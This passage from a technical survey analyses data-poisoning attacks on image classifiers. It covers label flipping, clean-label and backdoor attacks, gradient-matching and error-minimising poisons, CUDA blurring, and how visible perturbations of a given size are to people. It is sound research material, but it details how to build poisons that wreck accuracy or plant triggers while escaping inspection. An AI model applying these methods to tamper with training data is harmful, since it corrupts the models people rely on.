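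Flipped labels leave no odd marks in the pictures, but anyone who compares a picture with its label can spot them. Clean-label poison passes that inspection. Random flips are also a weak attack. Choosing the most damaging labels to flip is an NP-hard problem, according to Cinà and colleagues, and random choices can do far less damage. Khan and Abusaqer's experiment therefore shows only that the random forest resists random flips.

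Label flipping can be used in backdoor attacks as well as availability attacks. Zhao and colleagues describe FLIP, which plants a backdoor in CIFAR-10 models by changing as few as 2% of the labels and no pixels. Other backdoor attacks change both labels and pixels. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), the attacker picks a random fraction of the training set, adds to each image a perturbation computed from that image, and replaces its label with the target class.

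The table sorts some of these attacks by slot.

| Attack | Outer loss | Outer data | What the attacker may do | Poisoned fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM attack of 2012 | hinge loss, maximised | clean validation images | add an image with a wrong label | 1 image added to 100 |
| Adversarial examples as poison (Fowl and colleagues) | cross-entropy, maximised | clean images in general | change pixels by up to 8/255, keep labels | 100% |
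| BetaPoisoning (Cinà and colleagues) | none that uses the victim's model | clean test images, for scoring only | add mixtures of images with a wrong label | 20% in the speed tests |
| Random label flipping (Khan and Abusaqer) | none | clean test images, for scoring only | change labels | 5%, 10%, 20% |
| Poison Frogs (Shafahi and colleagues) | distance between features, minimised | one target image | add altered images, keep labels | 1 in 1,801, or about 0.1% in full training |
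| Multi-view attack (Chen and colleagues) | loss towards a wrong label, minimised | many views of one object | change pixels within a limit, keep labels | about 1% |
| White-square backdoor (Khan and Abusaqer) | none | clean and stamped test images, for scoring only | stamp images and change their labels | 5%, 10%, 20% |

### How the surveys state the problem

Surveys use similar notation but disagree on the formula. Cinà and colleagues name a set of permitted manipulations, allow labels to change or stay the same, and define θ* as one of possibly several minimisers of the training loss.

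The formula in the 2025 survey by Zhao and colleagues has no feasible set, so taken literally, it lets the attacker add any number of images of any kind. The survey discusses stealth elsewhere as a separate property. Its formula for targeted attacks also mistakenly has "arg max" in the outer line, although the text describes a minimisation at both levels. Maximising there would make the model less likely to give the target the label the attacker wants.

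The formula in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) includes a pixel limit and the number of added images, but it requires every poisoned image to have a changed label. This rules out all clean-label attacks, including Poison Frogs, even though the survey discusses them a few pages later. The 2022 version is still the most complete of the three.

Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study data owners who poison their images for protection and want authorised users to be able to detect the poisoning. They define an attack differently, as a mapping δ that takes any image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a perturbation in which no value exceeds ε in size. The poisoned image is x + δ(x), and the label stays the same.

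Unlike a list of separate perturbations δ₁, δ₂, …, a mapping also applies to images outside the training set, so anyone who has it can perturb validation images too. However, the definition excludes label flipping, added images and large visible triggers. It also has no parameter for the poisoned fraction, although the mapping can return a zero perturbation for some images.

Zhu and colleagues also replace the outer maximisation with a condition. A poison works if every network with a low loss on the poisoned distribution also achieves the attacker's goal, such as a high loss on clean images. An attack can meet this condition without being the most damaging one possible. Because the condition covers every network that fits the poison, it doesn't depend on which minimiser the victim finds. Taken strictly, though, it is very hard to meet, because a large network can often fit clean and poisoned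 images at once, and one such network is enough to violate it.

### Where the template strains

Khan and Abusaqer added the white square in their experiment by a fixed rule and optimised neither the pixels nor the labels. Goldblum and colleagues nevertheless regard poisoning as fundamentally a two-level problem and other methods as heuristic approaches to it. Zhao and colleagues list two-level optimisation as one of six families of algorithm, with heuristics and label flipping among the others. Both views make sense if the formula describes the attacker's problem and the algorithms are ways of solving it. The formula can then be used to score the white square by the resulting model, but it doesn't explain where the square came from or imply that no better trigger exists. This trigger already had a success rate of 100%, so optimisation could hardly have made it more reliable, though it could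 have made it harder to see or effective with fewer images.

Poison Frogs optimises the poison, but its objective doesn't include a trained victim model. The attacker matches the poison's features to the target's in a fixed network and expects a model trained on the poison to misclassify the target. This worked for transfer learning but failed for a single poison in full training, where the network's features changed.

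Backdoor attacks differ from the formula in another way. The attacker must put the trigger on an image after training, and so needs access to the model's inputs as well as its training set. In some backdoor attacks, the attacker also trains the model on the customer's behalf, so no independent victim solves the inner problem.

The template also assumes that the victim succeeds in minimising the training loss. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack called TensorClog that tries to stop the victim from reaching θ* by making the gradients during training so small that the network barely learns. It was only mildly successful, and only when the attacker knew the victim's fixed feature extractor. Sosnin and colleagues' formulation can represent this case because it defines θ as the output of a specific training procedure, including its starting parameters and the order of the images, rather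 than as the minimiser of the training loss.

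## How is the problem approximated for deep networks?

To poison a deep network, attackers replace part of the two-level problem with something easier to compute. Some methods keep the loss on clean images as the goal but follow only a few steps of the victim's training. Others leave out the victim's response, or the clean images, and optimise a quantity that tends to correlate with damage. In the best-known comparison, from 2021, the methods that departed most from the two-level problem did the most damage.

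### The cost of one exact step

Suppose the attacker has a poisoned training set and wants to improve it by one gradient step. Each pixel affects the parameters every time the victim's program uses the image. Let θₜ be the parameters after t training steps, η the learning rate (the step size) and Sₜ the matrix of derivatives of θₜ with respect to X, the numbers the attacker controls. One step of training is

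θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇θ L(θₜ, X)

and differentiating it with respect to X gives

Sₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) Sₜ − ηMₜ

Here I is the identity matrix, and Hₜ and Mₜ are the Hessian and the mixed second derivatives from the two-point example, evaluated at θₜ. The last term is the direct effect of the data on this step. The term before it carries forward the effect of all earlier steps, because a change in the parameters at one step alters the gradient at every later one. The attacker wants the slope Sᵀ∇θV, with S and ∇θV evaluated at the end of training.

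For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, S would have about 11 million rows and 154 million columns. Automatic differentiation avoids storing S by working backwards from the last training step with a single vector, but it needs the parameters from every step. With the training schedule in *MetaPoison* (batches of 125 images and 200 passes through CIFAR-10), the victim takes 80,000 steps, and storing the parameters from all of them would take about 3.5 terabytes. The backward calculation also takes at least as long as the training run. The result is one gradient step on the poison. Because that step changes the poison, the victim has to be trained again from the beginning before the next one. The attacks described below take dozens or hundreds of gradient steps on the poison.

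Even with unlimited computing power, numerical errors would grow with each training step that the calculation traces back. The exact gradient also applies to only one training run, with one set of starting parameters and one order of batches, and the victim will use others. An attacker therefore needs a poison that works on average over many possible runs, and a rough answer for several runs can be better than an exact answer for one.

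### Unrolling a few steps

The most direct approximation, called unrolling, is to write out a small number K of training steps and differentiate through only those. This can miss much of the trained model's response to a change in the data. In the two-point regression, with half the squared error as the loss, the curvature at the clean data is 5. If the model starts at its trained value and the learning rate is 0.1, K steps capture a share 1 − 0.5ᴷ of the true response, which is 50% after one step, 75% after two and 97% after five. If the curvature were 0.005, two steps would capture 0.1%, and capturing half would take about 1,400 steps.

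Deep networks have many directions in which the loss is nearly flat, and a short unrolling misses most of the parameters' response along them. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* shows that the unrolled gradient converges to the implicit gradient, −MᵀH⁻¹∇θV, as the number of unrolled steps K goes to infinity. This holds if the model starts at its trained parameters and the learning rate is small enough for the sum to converge. Unrolling a single step amounts to replacing H with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature.

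Muñoz-González and colleagues used fairly long unrollings, of between 60 and 200 steps for deep networks according to *MetaPoison*. Their back-gradient optimisation runs the training procedure in reverse, recomputing earlier parameters from later ones instead of storing them. The attack did well on small subsets of MNIST, with about 1,000 training images. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) ran it on the full dataset with a poisoned fraction of 3%. Against a small convolutional network (one that scans an image with the same filters everywhere), the attack took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, and lowered accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. Part of the trouble is that the attack makes its poisoned images one at a time.

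*MetaPoison* goes to the other extreme and unrolls two steps:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α ∇θ L(θ₀, X)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α ∇θ L(θ₁, X)

where α is the learning rate. The attacker then changes X in the direction that lowers the outer loss at θ₂, which in this targeted attack is the loss towards the wrong label on one chosen image. The argument for stopping at two is that, under mild conditions, the error from leaving out further steps shrinks exponentially with K, while numerical error grows. The regression example agrees about the exponential, though the rate depends on the curvature and can be very slow.

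The effect of the two steps depends on the model they start from. Poisons made with one surrogate model overfitted to that model at that moment of its training and failed to steer freshly initialised ones. The poison has to push the victim in the right direction at any stage of its training, so *MetaPoison* uses 24 surrogates at staggered stages, from untrained to nearly two dozen epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Each update of the poison averages the gradient over all 24. Every surrogate then trains on clean data for another epoch, and any that reaches the end of the schedule starts again from new random parameters.

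Making 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images this way took about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU), with 60 updates of the poison. The computation needed rises steeply with the size of the dataset, because each unrolled step processes clean images as well as poisoned ones. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) put the method's computation at the equivalent of almost 9,000 epochs of ordinary training. They estimated that it would take more than 500 GPU-days for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

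*MetaPoison* is also much better at making a model misclassify a single image than at lowering the model's overall accuracy. When Lu and colleagues ran it with the availability objective and a poisoned fraction of 3%, it took 108 hours to lower a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.05 points.

### Training a network to make the poison

An attacker can train a second network, a generator, to produce a perturbation for each clean image instead of adjusting millions of pixel values separately. In DeepConfuse, the method from *Learning to Confuse* (2019), the generator g is an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and expands it again. The poisoned version of a clean image x is x + g(x).

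At each stage of a classifier's training on poisoned images, the algorithm makes a trial update to the classifier, measures its loss on clean images, and changes the generator to increase that loss. This keeps the outer objective of the original problem but evaluates it after only one update. The generator can also perturb images that did not exist when the attacker trained it. According to Fowl and colleagues, training takes five to seven GPU-days even for simple datasets.

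Lu and colleagues' attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), combines a generator with the implicit gradient. A surrogate for the victim takes 20 ordinary training steps, and then the generator takes one step along −MᵀH⁻¹∇θV to raise the validation loss. The formula assumes that the surrogate has finished training, so using it after 20 steps is an approximation. An iterative solver handles the inverse of H. The generator produces all the poisoned images at once, so the running time doesn't grow with their number.

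An experiment with a three-layer network on MNIST shows how much the surrogate's response matters. The full attack lowered accuracy by 1.50 percentage points. When the surrogate took no training steps, and so did not change in response to the poison, accuracy fell by only 0.02 points. When the attacker tried to raise the loss on the training set instead of the validation set, accuracy rose slightly. A higher training loss need not reduce accuracy, because a model can do badly on a few added images and still classify clean ones well.

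On CIFAR-10, with 3% of images added, TGDA lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points, from 94.95% to 89.41%. This was more than twice the drop *MetaPoison* achieved in the same test, but it took 162 hours on eight GPUs. TGDA has no explicit pixel limit either. Lu and colleagues first train the generator to reproduce its input, so its output starts out looking like ordinary images, and then check afterwards how far the poison has moved. They have loosened the original problem's C to make it easier to search.

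### Matching gradients

Training data affect the victim's model only through the gradients computed from them. If an attacker can make the poisoned images produce the same gradient as a harmful objective would, ordinary training will optimise that objective. Geiping and colleagues based Witches' Brew on this idea.

Let a be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the parameters, and b the gradient of the training loss on the poisoned images. A small training step moves the parameters by −ηb, which changes the attacker's loss by about −η aᵀb. The attacker's loss therefore falls whenever the angle between a and b is less than 90 degrees. The lengths of the two gradients vary greatly during training, so the attack matches only their directions, by minimising the alignment loss

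1 − aᵀb / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

over the perturbations. This is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed.

Geiping and colleagues prove that the victim will approach a point where the attacker's loss is flat, provided the training steps are small enough and the full training gradient stays aligned with the attacker's gradient from some stage onwards. The alignment condition is a strong assumption, because the attacker optimises alignment only at the parameters of one model trained on clean data and hopes that it carries over to all the other parameters the victim passes through during training. Measurements on a ResNet-18 were encouraging, with the average alignment staying positive throughout training on the poisoned set but soon turning negative during training on the clean set.

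The attack takes little compute because nothing has to be unrolled and only the poisoned images enter b. It poisoned ImageNet in under four GPU-hours. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and a limit of 16/255, it made a ResNet-18 misclassify the target in 90% of trials, compared with 42.5% for the more elaborate *MetaPoison*.

Victims commonly shift, crop and mirror their training images at random to enlarge the training set without collecting more images. When a victim did this, the success rate of a poison made without these changes fell from 100% to 32.5%. Applying the same random changes while making the poison raised the rate to 91.25%.

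Fowl and colleagues adapted gradient matching to availability attacks in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*. The attacker imitates the gradient of the "reverse" cross-entropy, −log(1 − p), over the whole clean training set, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. Minimising this loss lowers p, and because the loss can't fall below zero, the attacker avoids having to maximise the ordinary cross-entropy, which has no upper bound. The algorithm starts from random perturbations and takes 240 steps to improve the alignment with this gradient. After each step, it reduces any pixel change that exceeds the limit to the limit. It does this eight times from different starting points and keeps the best result.

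For availability attacks, it is harder to justify assuming that poisons optimised at one set of parameters will work at another. Misclassifying a single image hardly disturbs the rest of training, so a victim of Witches' Brew ends up with a model much like the clean one on which the attacker optimised. A successful availability attack produces a very different model, so the attacker has matched gradients at parameters that the victim, training from scratch, never comes near.

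### Adversarial examples from a frozen model

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl and colleagues drop the inner problem entirely. With θ′ for the parameters of their fixed clean model, they solve

maximise over δ in C: Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ′), yᵢ )

In the approximation, the attacker maximises the loss of a clean model on poisoned images, rather than the loss of a poisoned model on clean images as in the original problem. The attacker uses projected gradient descent, taking 250 small steps that raise the loss and cutting the pixel changes back to the limit after each step.

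The two-point regression shows what can go wrong when the roles are swapped. The clean model is w = 1, and its squared error on each training point is 0.04 at every corner of the attacker's square. After retraining, the damage at those four corners ranges from 0.001 to 0.040. An attacker working from the frozen model therefore has no reason to choose the best poison over one that does almost nothing. The method's success on images is an experimental finding about deep networks that the objective doesn't guarantee.

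Fowl and colleagues also tried a class-targeted version, which moves every image of one class towards a fixed wrong class, such as hens towards ostriches. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, the two versions had similar effects: a ResNet-18 reached 7.25% accuracy with the class-targeted version and 6.25% with the plain one. On ImageNet, the class-targeted version was much more effective, reducing accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, compared with 36.63% for the plain one. Their explanation is that, with 1,000 classes to choose from, the plain attack pushes most images towards a few of them. The added patterns are then only weakly related to the images' labels, and the network does not learn to use them.

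An attacker can perturb each picture as it arrives, without waiting for the rest of the collection. This suits a company whose users upload images all day, though the company first needs a reasonably good model of its own.

### Error-minimising noise

Huang, Ma and colleagues turned the sign around in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021). Their error-minimising noise makes the training loss as low as possible:

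minimise over θ and δ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

with the usual limit on each δᵢ. The algorithm alternates between training a surrogate model on the perturbed images and adjusting the perturbations so that the surrogate's loss falls further.

Many papers describe this as two-level optimisation. In a footnote to *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) correctly object that it is a min-min problem, which the algorithm solves by alternating. In the stated problem, the leader and the follower have opposing goals, so the attacker needs the derivative of θ*, which takes a lot of computation. In the min-min problem, both minimise the same objective. The order doesn't matter, because minimising over θ and then over δ has the same lowest value as minimising over both together. The algorithm can therefore improve θ and δ in turn, without passing a derivative through the victim's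 training.

The objective also omits the clean images. A large network that has memorised the original photographs has a training loss near zero with δ = 0, so leaving every picture unchanged already nearly minimises the objective. In the two-point regression, the training error is zero on the clean points. Moving the inputs to 0.9 and 1.8 also gives zero training error, but with w = 1.11 and a squared error of 0.028 on the validation point. The two datasets therefore have the same min-min objective value, although only the second damages the model.

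So the damage must come from the steps the algorithm takes. Early on, the surrogate has learned little about the pictures, and the quickest way to lower its loss is to add a faint pattern that reveals the label. The victim's model then learns this pattern instead of what the pictures show.

The min-min objective works very well when the attacker perturbs the whole training set, but hardly at all otherwise. In tests by Lu and colleagues, a ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 19.93% after training on a fully perturbed CIFAR-10. When they added perturbed images amounting to 3% of a clean training set, accuracy fell by only 0.19 points, compared with 5.54 for TGDA. The min-min objective leaves out the loss on clean data, which an attacker who controls only a small share of the data has to take into account.

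Fowl and colleagues also raise the practical objection that the alternating procedure needs the whole training set at once, which a platform that collects pictures over time doesn't have.

### CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255

Fowl and colleagues compared these methods in 2021, each with a new ResNet-18 trained on a fully poisoned CIFAR-10.

| Poison | What the attacker optimises | Accuracy on clean images |
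|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.56% |
| Random noise | nothing | 90.52% |
| TensorClog | size of the training gradients, minimised | 84.24% |
| Gradient alignment | match with a harmful gradient | 53.67% |
| DeepConfuse | clean loss after one training step, maximised | 31.10% |
| Error-minimising noise | training loss, minimised | 19.85% |
| Adversarial poisoning | loss of a frozen clean model, maximised | 6.25% |

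Of the methods listed, only DeepConfuse and gradient alignment try to raise the loss on clean images. The two strongest attacks don't measure that loss. Optimising a simple objective thoroughly may work better than optimising the right one badly. The table isn't enough to establish this, because the methods also differ in their surrogates and in the amount of computation they used.

The numbers are also less comparable than they look. The figures for random noise and TensorClog match those in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* to two decimal places, so they were probably carried over from those earlier experiments. The earlier experiments used a different training recipe, and their unpoisoned model reached 93.16% instead of 94.56%.

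The accuracy after an attack depends on the training recipe as well as the poison. For the alignment attack, Fowl and colleagues reported that the victim's accuracy was 36.83% with their own training procedure and 55.34% with one from a popular public code repository, using the same network and pixel limit. Their experiments on defences give a third baseline of 44.82%. This spread is larger than the gap between several neighbouring rows of the table. The inner problem is therefore not fully specified until the learning rates, the number of epochs and the random changes to the images are fixed.

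A later test reversed the order of the top two methods. In *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Fang, Li and colleagues used the same limit and the same type of network, which reached 94.66% accuracy on clean data. Error-minimising noise lowered this to 13.20% and class-targeted adversarial poisoning to 22.51%, compared with 19.85% and 7.25% in 2021. These results don't establish which method is stronger, but both clearly beat random noise.

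The differences between recipes become much larger if the victim uses adversarial training. Fang and colleagues let the victim train against fresh alterations of up to 4/255. Accuracy was then 88.62% with error-minimising noise and 89.51% without any poison, so the attack had practically no effect. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) responds by building the victim's new procedure into the objective:

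minimise over θ and δ: the average of [ maximum over small α of ℓ( f(x + δ + α; θ), y ) ]

where α is the alteration that the victim's training adds. Noise made this way held the adversarially trained model to 48.16% in the same tests.

Fang and colleagues argue that this remedy is too weak. The alterations α are smaller than the noise δ, so in their view the surrogate trains on nearly the same images as before and never becomes robust in the way the victim's model does. In their version, the attacker computes the noise first and then trains the surrogate adversarially on the result. They also add a penalty that pushes the surrogate's predictions on clean images towards equal probabilities for all labels, so that the calculation includes the clean images again. Accuracy under adversarial training fell to 23.12%. Each of these methods approximates the inner problem for a particular kind of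 victim, and the poison is much less effective against a different kind.

### The two-level problem again, in 2026

In *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, Liao, Dangel and Yu return to the original formulation. A hypergradient is the gradient of the outer loss, including the effect of the victim's response. The hard part of computing it is multiplying H⁻¹ by a vector. Iterative solvers approximate this product poorly in a few iterations when the curvature differs greatly between directions, as it does in deep networks.

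Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) replaces H with an approximation that a computer can invert directly. It treats each layer of the network separately and ignores the interactions between layers. Within a layer, it approximates the curvature as the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its part of H has nearly 69 billion entries, while the two small matrices have 262,144 entries each. The computer only has to invert the two small matrices, because the inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses.

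The first test added poisoned data amounting to 3% of the training set. With KFAC in place of the older solver, TGDA lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.44 points instead of 2.04, and took 6.2 hours instead of 21.5. The gain in speed is clear, but the gain in strength is doubtful because Lu and colleagues had reported a loss of 4.29 points for the original TGDA against a network of the same description. Their unpoisoned network was also more accurate (69.44% against 64.30%), which suggests another difference in training recipes. On MNIST, where the new runs of the old method closely matched the published results, KFAC increased the loss of accuracy from 2.78 to 5.40 points for logistic regression and from 1.48 to 3.99 for a small neural network.

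In the second test, the attacker perturbed all of CIFAR-10 with a generator network, using a small convolutional network as the surrogate. Liao, Dangel and Yu then trained new models on the result:

| Method | Accuracy of ResNet-18 | Accuracy of the small network | Time to make the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 92.36% | 86.89% | – |
| Two-level, truncated series for H⁻¹ (stocBiO) | 84.92% | 75.13% | 6.7 hours |
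| Two-level, iterative solver (AID-CG) | 78.23% | 57.32% | 11.5 hours |
| Two-level, no second derivatives (BOME) | 48.09% | 26.34% | 2.2 hours |
| Two-level, KFAC | 42.33% | 22.96% | 3.8 hours |
| Error-minimising noise | 32.71% | 21.83% | under 0.5 hours |

The first two solvers address the same problem as KFAC but do far less damage, so a good estimate of the curvature is worth having. However, error-minimising noise, which isn't a two-level method, was stronger and several times faster than any of them.

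The pixel limit in this test was 25/255, about three times the usual one. Liao, Dangel and Yu chose it because most of the two-level algorithms failed to produce effective perturbations below it. So the direct approach mostly did not work in their experiments at 8/255, the limit in the 2021 comparison, although the substitutes did.

By definition, the solution to the two-level problem is at least as damaging as any other poison in the feasible set, including error-minimising noise. If a solver returns something weaker, either it stopped short of the maximum, its generator can't express the best perturbations, or the surrogate doesn't predict well how the victim will respond. The last of these probably contributed here, since every two-level poison did much less damage to the ResNet-18 than to the type of network it was made for.

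Unrolling can also work at small limits. *When Priors Backfire*, by Li and colleagues, proposes BAIT, which unrolls the surrogate's training as *MetaPoison* does and works at 8/255, even against pretrained models. Its outer objective is different, though. The inner problem fits the surrogate to perturbed images with their true labels, as usual. In the outer problem, the attacker adds the perturbation for one class to images of another, say the dogs' perturbation to a picture of a ship, and minimises the loss towards the label "dog". This trains the perturbation to override what the picture shows. The problem does have two levels, but the attacker still measures success on perturbed images and measures the loss on clean ones only in the final test.

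## What does the small-perturbation constraint guarantee?

In the two-level problem, the feasible set C should contain only changes that a person would accept. Fowl and colleagues say it keeps the poisoned images "perceptually similar" to the clean ones, but define it by a limit on how much each pixel value may change. This limit guarantees that no pixel value changes by more than, say, 8 steps out of 255, but not that a person would accept the changes, so researchers have to test how people respond to the images.

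### Recognisable, invisible and correctly labelled

Papers on poisoning often treat three different requirements as one. An image is recognisable if a person can still tell what it shows. A change is imperceptible if a person can't tell that anyone has altered the image. A poison is clean-label if its label still looks correct.

An imperceptible change leaves an image as recognisable as before, but so can a visible one. For example, a white square in the corner of an MNIST digit is easy to see but does not make the digit harder to read. A limit on changes to images also does not cover labels, which an attacker can flip without altering any image.

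A person is also more likely to notice a change if they can compare the altered image with the original. The owner of a photograph can do this, but someone checking a scraped collection sees only the altered version and may blame a little grain or blur on a cheap camera.

### Two ways to measure a change

Let δ be the perturbation of one image, written as a list of changes δⱼ, one for each pixel value. The two usual measures of its size are the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm:

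‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δⱼ|

‖δ‖₂ = √( Σⱼ δⱼ² )

The maximum norm is the largest single change. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that limiting it does not restrict how many pixels the attacker modifies. The Euclidean norm combines all the changes, so many small ones can add up to as much as a few large ones.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If every value changes by 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, the maximum norm of the change is 0.031 and the Euclidean norm is √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, which gives a Euclidean norm of √3 ≈ 1.73. A faint pattern over the whole image and a single white dot therefore have almost the same Euclidean norm, but the dot's maximum norm is 1, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255.

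A Euclidean limit also means little without the size of the image. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of about 12.2.

Most attacks on image classifiers use the maximum norm, following work on adversarial examples. According to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), the norm was originally chosen because digital devices round their measurements and so don't register changes below a certain size. The same paper calls the norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", because human observers also respond to the number of pixels that change.

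An attacker who improves a perturbation by gradient steps will often step outside the limit. Projection replaces the result with the nearest perturbation that the limit allows. For the maximum norm, projection limits each value separately. With a limit of 8, a change of +11 becomes +8, −9 becomes −8, and +3 stays the same. For the Euclidean norm, projection multiplies every value by the same factor, which is about 0.7 if the perturbation's length is 2.5 and the limit is 1.74. The attacker must also keep the finished pixel values between 0 and 255.

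Fowl and colleagues found that perturbations made this way changed most pixel values by the maximum permitted amount, so they gave their random-noise baseline the maximum change at every pixel. The upper bound of 1.74 is therefore also close to the size of a typical CIFAR-10 poison at 8/255.

### Can people see a change of 8/255?

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed bird photographs to 330 people recruited online. Each person judged 50 pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, some clean and others altered by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps. People did poorly on the smallest changes but spotted most of the pictures altered by 4 steps and over 80% of those altered by 8. The altered pictures were adversarial examples, not poisons. Participants had seen examples of altered images and knew what to look for, so this was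 a stricter test than a casual glance at a dataset.

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) found lower detection rates for face photographs. It tests noise that people can add to their photographs to stop others from adapting an image generator to their faces. Viewers judged 30 pairs of original and altered photographs at each limit. Their error rate was 65.0% at 4/255, 39.2% at 8/255 and 11.7% at 16/255. At 8/255, viewers were right about 61% of the time, a little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

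How visible a change is also depends on its pattern. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares four attacks on models that process images and text, all with a limit of 16. Ten participants each saw 40 altered images, were told that half were altered, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two.

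Whether people can see a change of a given size also depends on the kind of picture. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a panel of six US election security experts judged by majority vote that changes of 16/255 to ballots were imperceptible. Most viewers of the face photographs could see changes of that size.

These results don't support the common description of 8/255 as imperceptible. Fowl and colleagues more carefully call 4/255 "almost imperceptible" on ImageNet, though even at that limit most of Redgrave and Czajka's viewers could tell that images had been altered. The studies tested whether people noticed an alteration, and a bird with a little noise over it is still easy to recognise. For ordinary photographs, 8/255 is a reasonable limit for keeping images recognisable, but it hides the change poorly.

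### Where norms and viewers disagree

A change can have a large norm and still go unnoticed. Suppose a 32 by 32 colour picture has a black left half and a white right half, and the boundary moves one pixel to the right. A column of 32 pixels turns from white to black, which changes 96 values (three per pixel) by 1 each. The maximum norm of the change is 1 and its Euclidean norm is √96 ≈ 9.8, more than five times the 1.74 above, although hardly anybody would notice it. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes this point about slight rotations and shifts in general.

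The opposite can happen in a dark photograph. If an animal is only 16 steps brighter than the background, an attacker with a limit of 8 can erase it by darkening the animal by 8 and brightening the background by 8. The image would meet the pixel limit, but its label would no longer look right.

The Euclidean norm is especially bad at ensuring that a slightly changed image keeps its correct label. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the example of an MNIST 7 and an MNIST 9 that are only 3.21 apart in Euclidean distance. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.2 gives a larger distance, 5.6, yet the digit stays readable. The maximum norm correctly ranks the change of digit as larger, at 0.996 compared with 0.2 for the noise. This is a better argument for the maximum norm than the rounding done by digital devices. It also casts doubt on the experiment by Grazzi and colleagues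 in which attackers could move MNIST digits by a Euclidean distance of up to 5. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that limit would let an attacker turn some digits into others.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared human judgements with the whole family of pixel norms and with three alternatives, including distances between a neural network's features. None of them fitted the human data. The closest was the 3-norm, which adds up the cubed sizes of the pixel changes and takes the cube root.

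Some researchers therefore use a learned measure. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) sets the limit with LPIPS, which passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal activations. LPIPS correlates better with human judgements of similarity, but it makes the feasible set depend on a network that may itself be open to attack, which *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) investigates. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports LPIPS and another similarity score for its altered images at 8, 16 and 32 steps. It still avoids calling any of the changes imperceptible, because these scores measure distortion and not what people see.

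### CUDA: a poison without a pixel limit

CUDA, a method from Sadasivan and colleagues, shows what an attacker gains by not limiting the norm of the perturbation. It blurs the images in each class with a random filter specific to that class. For CIFAR-10, each filter is a 3 by 3 table of weights with a single 1, and the final step divides an image's values by the largest of them.

Suppose a row of pixels crosses a sharp edge, with values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the filter has weights 0.3, 1, 0.3. Each new value is the old one plus 0.3 times each of its neighbours, which gives 0, 0, 0.3, 1.3, 1.6, 1.6 if the white area continues to the right. Dividing by the largest value, 1.6, gives 0, 0, 0.19, 0.81, 1, 1. The edge is a little softer, and the two pixels next to it have changed by 0.19, or about 48 steps out of 255, which is six times the usual limit. The division can change a dim photograph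 even more, because it brightens the whole image until its brightest value is 1.

To test whether the blur destroys the content of the pictures, Sadasivan and colleagues applied one random filter to all ten classes. A ResNet-18 trained on those images reached 90.47% accuracy on clean test images, about four points less than after training on the originals. With a different filter for each class, it reached 18.48%. The blur therefore leaves enough in the pictures for a network to learn from, and most of the damage comes from the link between filter and class.

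CUDA's images keep their labels and remain recognisable, but anyone who has the original can see the change. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that without the original, a viewer may find it hard to tell one poisoned image from an ordinary blurred photograph, though somebody might still notice if an entire dataset were blurred. A stronger blur does more damage but is easier to see, so they chose a strength that balances the two. For larger images of 224 by 224 pixels, they used 9 by 9 filters with one weight of 1 and the rest at most 0.06.

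Dropping the limit on pixel changes and blurring the images also helps the attacker against victims who use adversarial training, because that training prepares a model for small additive changes, not for blur. Blurring has other weaknesses, which depend on what the victim does to the images.

### How the damage grows with the limit

A larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the worst possible damage can't shrink as the limit grows. How fast the damage grows in practice depends on the attack. The table gives the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 models after Fowl and colleagues poisoned the whole training set with gradient alignment or adversarial examples. A dash means there is no figure for that limit.

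| Dataset | Attack | No poison | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Alignment | 65.70% | – | 37.58% | 27.49% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial, plain | 66.56% | 45.07% | 36.63% | – |
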